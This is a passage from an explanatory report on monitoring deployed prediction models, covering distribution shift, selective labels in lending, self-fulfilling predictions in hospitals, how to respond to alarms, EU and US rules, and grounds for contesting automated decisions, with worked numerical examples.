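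Better formulas cannot remove the main obstacle. Suppose 20% of a lender's past applicants had a short credit history, and that 20% of them defaulted, compared with 5% of the rest. The overall default rate was 8%. Now 25% of applicants have a short history. The lender can explain this in two ways:

- Under covariate shift, people with a given history default as often as before. The new default rate is 0.25 × 20% + 0.75 × 5% = 8.75%.
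- Under label shift, defaulters and repayers each look as they did before, but there are more defaulters. Half of past defaulters had a short history, compared with 17.4% of repayers. For 25% of all applicants to have one, the default rate must have risen to 23%.

A model that predicts repayment for everyone is therefore wrong about 9% of the time in one case and 23% in the other, even though the applications are identical. More generally, *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves that a method that correctly estimates a model's error under covariate shift will give the wrong answer under label shift, and vice versa, so no method works for every kind of shift.

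Leest and colleagues show how much damage a wrong assumption can do. They used a model that predicts which subscribers will leave a music-streaming service. They measured its performance by F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value on a scale from 0 to 1. In one scenario, customers actually became less active. In another, a fault in the data pipeline recorded zero activity for a random half of customers. The drop in recorded activity looks similar in both scenarios, but customers are more likely to leave only when the drop is real.

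The team tried two standard methods. Reweighting gives more weight to past customers who resemble the current ones, and assumes that customers with the same record still behave as they did before. Optimal transport matches each current record to a past one and uses the past record's outcome, and assumes that only the way data are recorded has changed. The table gives the average error in the estimated F1 score.

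| What changed | Reweighting | Optimal transport | Assuming no loss of performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' behaviour | 0.01 | 0.41 | 0.12 |
| The recording of activity | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Both | 0.11 | 0.36 | 0.06 |

Each method worked well when its assumption held, but when it did not, the company would have done better to assume that performance had not changed. Leest and colleagues suggest recording faults in the data pipeline as they happen, so that the deployer can reproduce them on old cases with known outcomes. This generally improved the estimates in their experiments, but it cannot help with unrecorded changes.

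*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) recommends that a deployer first state what kind of shift it assumes. If it can verify that assumption, it may not need new outcomes. Otherwise it needs to find out the true outcomes for some current cases.

### Prediction-powered risk monitoring

A few true outcomes go further if the deployer combines them with predicted outcomes for the remaining cases. Predicted outcomes are plentiful but biased, and the true ones reveal how large the bias is. Zhang and colleagues build their prediction-powered risk monitoring on this idea. It works as follows:

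1. In each period, the deployer finds out the true outcome for a few randomly chosen cases. In the experiments, this was one case for every 15 without a true outcome.
2. A second model predicts the outcome of every case, including those with a known outcome.
3. The deployer calculates the monitored model's average loss on the unlabelled cases, treating the predicted outcomes as if they were true.
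4. On the labelled cases, it calculates the loss twice, once with the true outcomes and once with the predicted ones. The difference is an estimate of the bias, and the deployer adds it to the figure from step 3.
5. It feeds the corrected estimates into a sequential test, which raises an alarm when the loss has clearly passed the limit.

In symbols, the estimate for each period is

η × (predicted loss, unlabelled cases) + (true loss, labelled cases) − η × (predicted loss, labelled cases)

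where η controls how much the method relies on the predicted outcomes. At η = 0 it uses only the true ones.

Suppose a model has read 1,100 recent scans at a hospital, and specialists establish the right diagnosis for 100 of them. The model was wrong on 22 of those 100. When its readings are compared with a second model's diagnoses instead, it appears wrong on 16 of the same 100 scans and on 15% of the other 1,000. With η = 1, the estimated error rate is 15% + (22% − 16%) = 21%.

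Adding the second model's predictions can make the estimate more precise. The 100 true diagnoses alone would give an estimate of 22% with a standard error of 4.1 percentage points. If, in 90 of the 100 cases, the specialists and the second model agree on whether the monitored model was right, the combined estimate has a standard error of 3.3 points, about the same as 156 true diagnoses alone would give. If they agree in only 80 cases, the standard error rises to 4.6 points, and the hospital would do better to ignore the second model. Zhang and colleagues therefore set η from earlier cases, so that the method relies less on the second model when its predictions are uninformative. A poor second model can delay the alarm, but the limit on false alarms still holds.

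In the experiments, the method raised alarms slightly earlier. In the image simulation described earlier, the alarm came about 40 steps sooner, while a monitor that used no true outcomes raised no alarm. In another test, the team gave a language model harder questions from step 200. Its risk passed the limit at step 280, and the alarm came at about step 500 instead of 530. Alarms came earlier with a better second model, on average at step 509 with the weakest and step 450 with the strongest. The team allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm in most of these tests. With the more usual 5%, every monitor that uses true outcomes would be slower.

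The method also needs recent labelled cases that are representative of the unlabelled ones. A hospital can get these by asking specialists to diagnose a random sample of this week's scans. A lender must wait to learn whether this week's borrowers will repay, and the borrowers it approved are not a random sample of its applicants.

Rabanser and colleagues suggest a check for deployers who can label only a few new cases. They train a classifier to tell new cases from old ones, then find out the true answers for the cases it most confidently identifies as new. If the predictive model is often wrong on those, the shift is probably harmful. In their image experiments, this required labels for only 0.1% to 1% of the new cases. Because the labelled cases are the least familiar, the result could exaggerate the loss of accuracy across all new cases.

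### Outcomes that nobody sees

Lending is the standard example of selective labels, where the decision determines whose outcome becomes known. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses applications to LendingClub, an American online lender, from 2012. The dataset includes 53,367 loans that the company issued, of which 8,644 (16%) defaulted, and 337,277 applications that it rejected. From these data alone, the default rate among all applicants could be anywhere from 2%, if every rejected applicant would have repaid, to 89%, if none would have.

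A model that looks accurate for approved borrowers may be inaccurate for applicants as a whole. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research showing that tests on approved applicants systematically misrepresent both the accuracy and the fairness of credit models. Similar gaps in outcome data occur in bail decisions, where a court can learn whether defendants reoffend before trial only if they are released, and in medicine, where only patients who are tested get a firm diagnosis.

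Lenders have long tried to fill the gap with "reject inference", which estimates how rejected applicants would have repaid from the behaviour of similar approved ones. *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026) cites a 2004 study by Crook and Banasik that found it to work only under narrow conditions. The method needs two assumptions:

- Among people with the same recorded inputs, those who were approved and those who were rejected would repay equally often. This fails if loan officers also act on things they do not record, such as an applicant's manner in an interview.
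- Every kind of applicant has some chance of approval. This fails at LendingClub, which made no loans to people with a credit score below 660. They submitted 46% of the applications.

Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, extend this approach to a model about to be used on a new population. Their method corrects for selective labels and covariate shift together, and on intensive-care records it tracked the true error more closely than methods that corrected for only one. It assumes that past decisions depended only on recorded information. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) drops this assumption because decision-makers such as judges may know more than the records contain. As a result, it can give only a range of possible results, and only for some measures of loss.

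The data also do not always show whether a correction is right. A German bank accepted 4,000 of 9,780 applications for consumer credit, and 169 of those borrowers defaulted. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) reproduced an earlier correction for the rejected applicants, which the paper's own author had helped develop, and concluded that the data contained too little information to determine the correction. The paper also cites a 2026 finding by Scarone and Baeza-Yates that when a lender repeatedly retrains its model with reject inference, accuracy can rise while sensitivity collapses. This can happen because a model that predicts repayment for nearly everyone is usually right but misses most defaults.

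Comparing decision-makers is a partial remedy. Suppose a lender assigns applications to its officers at random, and one officer approves 60% while another approves 80%. Repayment on the more lenient officer's extra loans gives an idea of how applicants rejected by the stricter officer would have repaid. The comparison provides no information about applicants whom every officer rejects.

### Random approvals and audits

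The most reliable remedy is to approve some applicants at random. Suppose the car lender's model would refuse 600 people a year, and the lender approves one in ten of them at random. If 15 of those 60 borrowers default, the lender can estimate that 25% of all 600 would have defaulted. Some of the 600 will be like the woman with somebody else's debt on her credit report, and if they receive loans and repay them, that is evidence that the model was wrong about them. Without random approvals, the lender might hear about such mistakes only through complaints.

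If each default loses the lender $8,000, the 15 defaults cost $120,000, minus the interest from the other 45 loans. The experiment can also harm borrowers, who may lose the car and damage their credit record if they default. With only 60 loans, the estimated default rate has a 95% margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way, and the lender must wait as long for the result as for any other loan outcome. The lender can reduce the losses by giving people near the threshold a higher chance of approval than people far from it. It must then weight each loan by one divided by the borrower's chance of approval, so that a borrower who had a one-in-20 chance counts as 20 applicants.

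An audit serves the same purpose when an investigation can reveal the truth. Suppose a benefits agency investigates only the claims its model flags. It learns how many of those are fraudulent, but not how much fraud the model misses. If it also investigates 200 of its 10,000 unflagged claims and finds four fraudulent ones, it can estimate that the model missed about 200, though the plausible range is wide, roughly 55 to 500. The agency gets this estimate within weeks instead of years, but the audit takes investigators' time and subjects about 196 honest claimants to an investigation.

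Training on accepted cases alone can also make a model steadily worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) constructs an example in which the model accepts only one kind of applicant, and every accepted applicant turns out well. The new training data therefore contain only successes, and retraining pushes the model to the most confident setting available. More of this data would not correct the model, because it would still exclude the cases that could reveal the error.

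### When the prediction changes the outcome

Performativity causes a different problem, because the deployer sees every outcome but using the model has changed some of them. Often this is the model's purpose. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes American school districts that predict which pupils are unlikely to graduate and then give them extra help. If the help works, more of the predictions turn out to be wrong.

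Suppose a hospital model flags 100 patients, of whom 40 would deteriorate without treatment. Doctors treat all 100, and the treatment prevents half of the cases, so 20 patients deteriorate. The treatment has lowered the observed precision (or positive predictive value) from 40% to 20%, which sets off an alarm in a monitor that tracks precision, even though the model is as good as before at finding patients at risk.

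Retraining can then cause harm. In the new data, only 20% of these patients deteriorate, so the retrained model predicts a risk of about 20% for them. If the hospital treats only patients with a predicted risk above 30%, it will stop treating this group, and the share who deteriorate will return to 40%. If the hospital then retrains on those outcomes, the model will flag the group again, and the cycle can repeat. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) analyses this problem and notes that recent data, which a deployer would normally prefer for retraining, are the data that earlier interventions have altered.

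Some predictions help to make themselves true. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of a model that predicts a high chance of death, after which doctors withdraw life-saving treatment and the patient dies. Suppose such a model predicts death for 100 patients, of whom 40 would survive with treatment and 10 without it. If doctors treat them all, the model is right about 60 patients. If doctors withdraw treatment from them all, it is right about 90, because 30 more patients die.

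*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) shows that a model can harm a group of patients in this way and still rank patients well by risk after deployment. Because beneficial models can also rank patients well, a hospital cannot tell which kind it has by monitoring the AUC. Retraining on self-fulfilling outcomes would reinforce the error. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) cites studies in which people relied too heavily on a model's predictions, and the model produced more false positives after training on the resulting data.

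### Working out what would have happened

To separate the model's accuracy from the effect of treatment, the hospital has to estimate how many flagged patients would have deteriorated untreated. The most direct way is to leave a random sample of them untreated. If 20 of the 100 flagged patients go untreated, about eight will deteriorate, which gives the correct precision of 40%. Treatment would have prevented about four of those eight cases. A hospital can hardly justify that harm if it already knows the treatment works, but it may be able to justify withholding treatment if the benefit is uncertain or the treatment is scarce.

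The alternative is to use the patients whom doctors chose not to treat, and correct for how doctors made that choice. Suppose 50 of the 100 flagged patients are severe cases with a 60% risk if untreated, and the other 50 are mild cases with a 20% risk if untreated. Doctors treat 80% of the severe cases and 40% of the mild ones.

| | Severe | Mild | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients | 50 | 50 | 100 |
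| Left untreated | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Untreated patients who deteriorate | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Weight (1 / chance of no treatment) | 5 | 1.67 | |
| Weighted number who deteriorate | 30 | 10 | 40 |

Of the 40 untreated patients, 12 deteriorate, an unweighted rate of 30%. This is too low because doctors mostly left the mild cases untreated. The weighted total is 40 of 100, or 40%, which is correct.

The correction requires that doctors leave some patients of every kind untreated, and that they do not use information missing from the records to choose whom to treat. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, point out that these assumptions cannot be confirmed from the data. The more accurate a model is, the more likely the first assumption is to fail, because doctors who trust the model will treat nearly everyone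 it flags.

Feng and colleagues compared ways of monitoring a model that predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. Doctors can respond to a high score by booking a follow-up appointment, and the model estimates each patient's risk with and without one. The team considered three things to monitor, each with appointments either randomised or left to doctors' ordinary decisions.

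| What the monitor checks | Needs both choices for every kind of patient? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Average predictive values | Yes | Can miss a fault in one group |
| Predictive values in chosen groups | Yes, but can leave out groups that lack one choice | Works less well if the fault is in a different group |
| Whether any patients' predicted risks are too extreme | No | Can raise an alarm over a very small group |

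The last check avoids weights by comparing each outcome with the predicted risk for the choice the doctor made. In the earlier example, a model that predicted a 40% risk without treatment and 20% with it would pass, since 20 of the 100 treated patients deteriorated. The check still assumes that doctors' ordinary decisions depend only on recorded information.

In simulations of 12 kinds of change, the last check was consistently the most sensitive of those that allowed for treatment. A monitor that ignored treatment was the fastest when the whole population changed, but only because precision had already dropped when doctors began to act on the model. In some other cases it was among the slowest. Randomised data gave faster alarms when the change affected patients who received the less common choice, and slower ones otherwise. For this model, Feng and colleagues therefore favour using the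 last check with doctors' ordinary decisions, so the hospital doesn't have to randomise care. They warn that an alarm might mean only that the model was poorly calibrated from the start.

Even with a correct figure for precision, the hospital cannot tell whether acting on the predictions helps anyone. *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction* (2020) argues that records from before the intervention contain no information about its effect. In the example of 100 flagged patients, a hospital whose treatment did nothing would observe a precision of 40%, twice that of a hospital whose treatment prevented half the cases. The random comparison gives both deterioration rates, 40% without treatment and 20% with it.

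## What should follow an alarm, and who makes sure that it does?

After an alarm, the deployer should check whether the model has got worse, find out why, repair the fault and test the result, while protecting the people the model is scoring. The deployer has to find the cause before attempting a repair, because retraining a model on faulty data can build the fault into it. For now, it is mostly up to deployers to make sure this happens. The EU has postponed its main requirements for credit scoring and hiring systems until December 2027, and the guidance for American banks is not enforceable.

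### Confirming the alarm

Many alarms are false. A hospital with 20 weekly control charts gets nearly three false alarms a year. If one of its models really fails each year, about three in four alarms are false.

The simplest way to check an alarm is to look at new cases. Suppose the clinic's model for missed appointments is normally wrong 20% of the time, but one week it is wrong 26% of the time. If nothing has changed, the next week's error rate has only about a 5% chance of being above 23%. The clinic must leave the first week out of this check, because it picked that week for its high error rate. Waiting for new cases is reasonable when a model helps to plan staffing, but a hospital whose sepsis alerts seem to be failing should act first and confirm afterwards.

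The deployer should also check whether the way it measures performance has changed. Leest and colleagues note that a change in how an organisation defines or records outcomes can alter a model's measured performance even if the model works as well as before. The AUC of the first Epic sepsis model depended heavily on the definition of sepsis, so a hospital could set off an alarm just by changing the definition it uses.

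### Dividing the loss among causes

Once outcomes are available, the deployer can calculate how much each cause contributed. Suppose 8% of the car lender's borrowers used to default, and now 19% do. The share of borrowers with a short credit history has risen from 20% to 40%, and the default rate among them has also risen from 20% to 40%. The default rate among everyone else is still 5%. The table gives the overall default rate for each combination of the old and new shares with the old and new default rates.

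| | Short-history borrowers default 20% of the time | Short-history borrowers default 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of borrowers have a short history | 8% | 12% |
| 40% of borrowers have a short history | 11% | 19% |

If the lender changes the mix of borrowers first, the mix adds 3 points and the higher default rate adds another 8. If it changes the default rate first, the default rate adds 4 points and the mix adds 7. The amount attributed to each change depends on the order because each change increases the effect of the other.

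A common solution is the Shapley value from game theory, which averages each cause's contribution over every possible order of the causes. Here the mix gets (3 + 7)/2 = 5 points and the default rate gets (8 + 4)/2 = 6, which add up to the full 11. The computation grows quickly with the number of causes, since ten possible causes can combine in 1,024 ways. Leest and colleagues cite a method that applies Shapley values to a model's performance, which requires outcomes from both periods and a diagram of which variables affect which others.

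Even a correct division can mislead the lender about what to do. In this example, 6 points come from a change in P(Y|X), the link between inputs and outcomes, which either concept shift or a data fault could produce. Leest and colleagues describe a music-streaming service whose software fails to match some subscribers with their listening records and gives them an activity of zero. Many of those people are still listening, so subscribers with a recorded activity of zero now leave less often. The link between the recorded input and the outcome has changed, although nobody's behaviour has. A company that mistook this for concept shift might retrain its model when it only needed to fix its database.

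### Counterfactual model testing

Leest and colleagues separate a changed population from faulty data by reproducing each on old cases with known outcomes. They call this counterfactual model testing, because it estimates how the model would have done on the old cases under today's conditions. It does not need any new outcomes. The steps are:

1. Keep a batch of past cases with known outcomes, along with a record of how the software produced each input, such as whether a lookup succeeded and how old the data were.
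2. Compare this record with the current one to find out which steps in the software have changed.
3. Damage the old cases in the same way. If age is now missing for 60% of people and the software fills in 33 instead, do the same to a random 60% of the old cases.
4. Give more weight to old cases that resemble the current ones, comparing them only on inputs that the fault did not affect.
5. Run the model on the altered cases and compare its predictions with the known outcomes. This gives an estimate of its current performance.
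6. Undo one fault and run the model again. The difference is the estimated gain from repairing that fault.

Missing values are easy to reproduce, but other faults need more preparation. If each customer's activity summary is two weeks out of date, the deployer needs the summaries from two weeks earlier, so it must have kept them. If the software has started to convert a value differently, for example by putting payment methods into the wrong categories, the deployer needs the original value stored with the converted one.

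The team tested the method by adding faults to real data, so that they knew the true effect of each fault. The data included 12 of the TableShift tasks, records from a music-streaming service and LendingClub loans. The table gives the average error in the estimated accuracy, in percentage points, when some inputs were missing.

| What the test reproduced | TableShift tasks | Subscribers leaving | Loan defaults |
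|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (assume no change) | 3.4 | 13.5 | 6.7 |
| The data faults only | 2.7 | 12.3 | 5.6 |
| The population change only | 2.5 | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| Both | 1.7 | 3.0 | 1.5 |

Reproducing both gave the best estimates in all three columns and in most of the study's other comparisons. The advantage over existing methods was sometimes small. On the loan data, optimal transport, which ignores population change, was off by only 1.6 points. When the team measured the loan model by F1 score instead of accuracy, assuming no change gave the best estimate.

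Estimates of what a repair would achieve also improved when the test took the current population into account. For the streaming model with missing inputs, the average error in the estimated accuracy gain fell from 1.6 points to 0.9.

These estimates can help a deployer decide what to fix first. In a 12-week demonstration, the team introduced five faults into the streaming model, while the true outcomes took 37 days to arrive. In week 6, the software failed to find the profiles of a substantial share of subscribers. This would worry anyone watching a dashboard, but repairing it would have gained little. Correcting how the software classified payment methods would have gained the most. In week 9, correcting the currency units was by far the most valuable repair. The full test identified it, while a test that ignored the change in population suggested that the repair would do slight harm.

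In week 8 of the demonstration, the share of subscribers who left nearly doubled and the model's performance fell sharply, but the test missed the decline. It had nothing to do with the added faults, and the team did not establish its cause. The method can reproduce only changes that appear in the inputs or in the records of the software, so it cannot detect a pure concept shift.

In the main experiments, Leest and colleagues also assumed that the deployer had correctly identified every fault. When they hid some of four simultaneous faults, the estimates got worse but were still better than ordinary reweighting as long as the deployer had identified at least one fault. No company has yet reported using the method on real faults, which may be harder to describe and reproduce.

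### Limiting harm during the investigation

Diagnosing the problem can take weeks, and the model may still be scoring people meanwhile. During that time, the deployer can warn the staff who use the scores, switch to a simpler model or have staff review more cases themselves. It can also adjust the output by hand, which bankers call an overlay.

Suppose the car lender finds that borrowers scored at 5% now default 8% of the time. It normally approves anyone scored below 8% at once, so it could lower that threshold to 5% until it has repaired the model. Applicants scored at 6% would then have to wait for a loan officer, and the officers would have more files to read.

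None of this corrects decisions the model has already influenced. The clinic's monitor took about 800 appointments to detect a rise in the error rate from 20% to 36%, and by then the model had made about 130 more errors than usual. A clinic that is planning its staffing has no past decisions left to correct, but a lender that discovers a faulty data feed should rescore the affected applicants and contact anyone it wrongly refused.

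### Choosing a repair

The right repair depends on the cause, and each has its own risks.

| Repair | When it fits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the data | A data feed or conversion is faulty | A model retrained on the faulty data may do worse on correct data |
| Recalibrate | The probabilities are wrong but the ranking is still good | A poor ranking stays poor |
| Retrain | The link between inputs and outcomes has changed | The new model may have new weaknesses |
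| Return to an older version | A recent update caused the problem | The older version may not suit current cases or software |
| Suspend the model | Errors could do serious harm and there is no quick repair | Staff may make more mistakes without it |

Recalibration keeps the model and changes only how its scores translate into probabilities. A standard method takes the old probability p and calculates a new one, q, from

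ln(q/(1 − q)) = a + b × ln(p/(1 − p))

The deployer chooses a and b to fit recent outcomes. Changing a moves all the probabilities up or down, and changing b spreads them out or draws them together. With a = 0.5 and b = 1, a borrower's predicted probability of 5% becomes 8%, and one of 12% becomes 18%. Because the lender has only two numbers to estimate, it needs far fewer recent outcomes than it would to fit a new model.

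But as long as b is positive, recalibration keeps the borrowers in the same order, so the AUC cannot improve, as in Rahman and Tabassum's loan study. Recalibration also treats everyone with the same score alike. If a factory closure has made borrowers in one town riskier, recalibration will also raise the estimated risk of people elsewhere with the same scores.

Retraining can correct the ranking, but it produces a different model, so the old model's stress tests do not apply to it. The recent data may also contain the fault that caused the alarm, or outcomes that the old model's predictions altered. Automatic retraining after every alarm is especially risky because nobody has looked for the cause.

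Returning to an older version is quick, and the deployer already knows how that version performed. Going back to the 2018 model helps if the new version was the problem, but it doesn't address a change in the borrowers since then.

Whether to suspend a model depends on what would replace it. If the model is wrong in 25% of cases and staff working alone are wrong in 30%, suspending it will lead to more mistakes. Many deployers have never measured how often staff are wrong without the model, but they could do so by having staff decide a sample of cases without seeing the model's scores.

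Before the repaired model goes back into normal use, the deployer should test it on recent cases that played no part in the repair, and repeat the stress tests if the model has been retrained. The deployer can also run the new version for a few weeks, recording its scores without showing them to staff. Even an obvious repair needs testing. In week 12 of the streaming demonstration, updating the out-of-date listening records would have lowered the F1 score, because the model would have missed more of the subscribers who were about to leave.

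### What hospitals do in practice

The best figures on how many deployers check their models come from a yearly survey by the American Hospital Association. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for hospitals that had adopted machine learning.

| Check | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, for most or all models | 62.6% | 70.7% |
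| Bias, for most or all models | 45% | 56.9% |
| Evaluation and monitoring after implementation | not reported | 58.1% |

Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, used the same 2024 survey but included hospitals whose predictive models were not built into the medical-record system. Their figures are a little lower, at 65.6% for accuracy, 52.9% for bias and 53.3% for monitoring. Almost half the hospitals (46.7%) did all three for most or all of their models, but a third (32.6%) did none of them on that scale.

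The true figures may be even lower. Only about half of the hospitals responded, and they described their own practice. Both teams gave more weight to the kinds of hospital that responded less often, but this cannot correct for every difference between hospitals that responded and those that didn't. For example, a hospital where nobody is in charge of its models may be less likely to return a survey about them. The answers also cover only how many models a hospital checks, not how well it checks them or what it does when one fails.

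Hospitals with fewer resources evaluate their predictive models less often. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* (Bielick, Awwad and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study of 2,425 hospitals in which well-resourced health systems evaluated their models significantly more often than rural hospitals, hospitals in deprived areas and critical access hospitals, which are small and mostly remote. Everson and colleagues report that in 2023 independent hospitals evaluated their models less often than members of larger systems. Local checks may matter most in these places, since a model built on patients from large medical centres may not suit a small rural hospital.

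A small hospital may also have too few cases to check a model properly. Bielick and colleagues suggest that similar hospitals pool their data and that vendors supply ready-made tools for local testing. They also question whether a hospital that cannot afford to evaluate a model safely should use it. Vendors are well placed to help, since 78% of the hospitals that used predictive models had at least one from their record-system vendor. But Huang and colleagues found that the share of hospitals unsure who had developed their models rose from 1.0% in 2023 to 16.8% in 2024, and those hospitals would not know whom to call after an alarm.

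### Who acts on the alarm

In their November 2026 review of 94 sources on monitoring in live use, Naveed and colleagues found that tools largely automate observing a system, detecting problems and notifying staff, but people still do much of the investigating and responding. None of the sources covered a whole system, from incoming data to the effects on the business, which makes it harder to trace a fault to its origin. Only two monitored concept shift, although it is common in tabular data.

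An alarm achieves little unless a particular person has the job of dealing with it. In *A Human-Centric Perspective on Model Monitoring* (Shergadwala, Lakkaraju and Kenthapadi, 2022), 13 practitioners described what they wanted from monitoring tools, and a common request was for clear findings they could act on. Naveed and colleagues add that monitoring depends on clear responsibilities, a procedure for escalating problems and an organisation able to act. The data scientist who gets the alarm, for example, may not have the authority to suspend a model that approves most of a lender's loans.

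### The EU's postponed duties

The EU AI Act has the most detailed rules on who must act, dividing the work between the "provider", usually the developer, and the deployer. Under Article 72, the provider of a high-risk system must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, following a written plan. Under Article 73, the provider must report serious incidents to the authorities. Article 26 requires the deployer to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If the deployer has reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use of the system.

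Most of the duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which came into force on July 27, changed the timetable.

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, such as those for credit scoring and hiring | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| Systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

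According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes, the stated reason was that the technical standards and the bodies that assess compliance were not ready. Systems already on the market also get a grace period, which the law firm Cuatrecasas discusses in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. These systems generally come under the high-risk rules only if their design later changes significantly, which could give developers a reason to leave an ageing model unchanged.

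The position of providers is less clear. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* says the postponement covers most of the duties in Chapter III of the Act, which contains the deployer's duty to monitor. The provider's duties to monitor and report incidents are in Chapter IX, and Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems in Digital Omnibus on AI* lists them as applying since August 2, 2026 to AI in certain regulated products. But the rules that define a high-risk system are also in Chapter III, so it is uncertain how far authorities could enforce the provider's monitoring duty before those rules apply.

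### American rules for devices and banks

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates AI that counts as a medical device. A manufacturer normally needs a new review before making a significant change to a device, which could discourage it from updating a model that has deteriorated. In a "predetermined change control plan", the manufacturer can describe the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and what risks they carry. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another review.

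Such a plan makes repairs easier, but it is optional for manufacturers and does not require hospitals to monitor anything. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 22 studies along with federal rules on AI in hospitals. It identifies weak post-market surveillance as one of four main gaps, even though the FDA had authorised more than 1,451 AI-enabled devices by the end of 2025.

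American banks have had guidance on model risk since 2011, but regulators replaced it on April 17, 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes good practice similar to the steps above. A bank should check whether each model still performs as expected when its customers, products or markets change, and consider an overlay, recalibration or redevelopment if any model does not. It should make clear who is responsible at each stage. The experts who examine its models should be independent enough to object and senior enough to get changes made. The same principles apply to models from vendors, even if the vendor keeps the code and data secret.

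The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor management of models leads to a violation of law or to unsafe practices. On the same day, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, withdrew its 1997 guidance for examiners on credit-scoring models. The OCC said in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the agencies planned to ask for comments on managing model risk, including banks' use of AI. The guidance does not cover car lenders that are not banks.

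## On what grounds can a person contest a prediction?

A person has strong grounds to contest a decision if the deployer used wrong data about them or overlooked evidence that would have changed the result. Disagreement between equally good models about the person is a reason to review the decision, but it does not show that the decision was wrong. An explanation of the model's output usually gives even weaker grounds, because it can reveal that the model makes mistakes in similar cases without showing that it made one in this case. A person may also object to the system itself, for example to a lender's cutoff for refusing applicants, even when the lender has applied its rules correctly.

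### Recourse and contesting

The car lender refused the woman because of somebody else's debt, so she has reason to contest the decision instead of seeking recourse. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, describe recourse as an attempt to change a future decision and contesting as an attempt to change a past one. An applicant who seeks recourse cooperates with the lender, accepting its judgement and asking how to meet its standard. Contesting is adversarial, and a lender that fears losing trust or being sued may not want the error found.

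One explanation is unlikely to serve both recourse and a complaint of discrimination. People seeking recourse need to know about things they can change, such as their savings, whereas a complaint of discrimination usually concerns things they can't easily change, such as race or age.

### Two ways for a decision to be wrong

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, distinguish decisions that misjudge the person from decisions that misjudge what the person's data justify. For the car loan, let Y be 1 if the woman would default and 0 if she would repay. Let x be her true data and x̃ the data in the lender's file. Let p(x) be the share of people with data x who would default, and p̂(x) the model's estimate of that share. The lender refuses anyone whose estimated risk of default is above 10%.

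| | When to refuse |
|---|---|
| Correct about the person | Y = 1 |
| Correct on the data | p(x) > 10% |
| What the lender does | p̂(x̃) > 10% |

A decision is "normatively contestable" if it differs from the decision in the first row, and "epistemically contestable" if it differs from the one in the second. "Normative" here refers to the lender's aim of lending to people who will repay, whether or not that aim is morally right. Freiesleben and colleagues chose this standard because most disputes never reach a court, and in a negotiation a lender will find it hard to defend a decision that conflicts with the lender's own aim.

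A refusal can be correct on the data and still wrong about the applicant. If a lender refuses 100 applicants with a true risk of 12%, every refusal is correct on the data, but 88 of the applicants would have repaid. None of the 88 can prove it, because nobody finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid. An applicant can more easily show that a refusal was wrong on the data, as it was in the woman's case. The lender refused her because its file put her risk at 12%, but her true data put it at 6%.

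### Why an explanation is seldom enough

Many researchers have hoped that explanations would give people grounds to contest decisions. An applicant would compare the explanation with common sense and find a conflict. Freiesleben and colleagues examined three popular explanation methods and asked what such a conflict would prove, assuming common sense is right.

| Method | What it provides | Common-sense rule | What a conflict proves |
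|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual explanation | Similar inputs that would get the opposite decision | Very similar people should get the same decision | A wrong decision somewhere nearby |
| LIME | The direction in which each input moves the estimate, from a simple linear model fitted near the case | A higher income should not count against an applicant | A wrong probability somewhere nearby |
| Anchors | Conditions that almost always lead to this decision in similar cases | Certain facts are enough to justify approval | A wrong decision somewhere nearby |

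In one example, a decision tree trained on German credit records refused an applicant who wanted to borrow 1,344 marks, but would have approved the same person for 1,382. It makes no sense to refuse someone for asking for too little, so at least one of the two decisions is probably wrong. But if the applicant is too risky at either amount, the refusal was correct and the mistake was the approval.

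The tree's predictions in this example are easy to challenge because it was right only 68% of the time, while approving everybody would have been right 70%. But the same reasoning applies to better models.

A conflict with LIME proves less, because a model can get a probability wrong and still make the right decision. In one of the paper's counterexamples, approval requires a 50% chance of repayment. As an input increases, the true chance rises from 55% to 65%, while the model's estimate falls from 90% to 70%. LIME would correctly show that the estimate moves in the wrong direction, but the model is still right to approve everyone in this range.

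The argument about Anchors doesn't hold if a valid common-sense rule covers the applicant herself. In that case, refusing her was wrong, and she doesn't need an Anchor to show it. The conclusion that the error may lie elsewhere applies only when the rule covers other people nearby. In practice, the hard part would be proving that the rule is valid.

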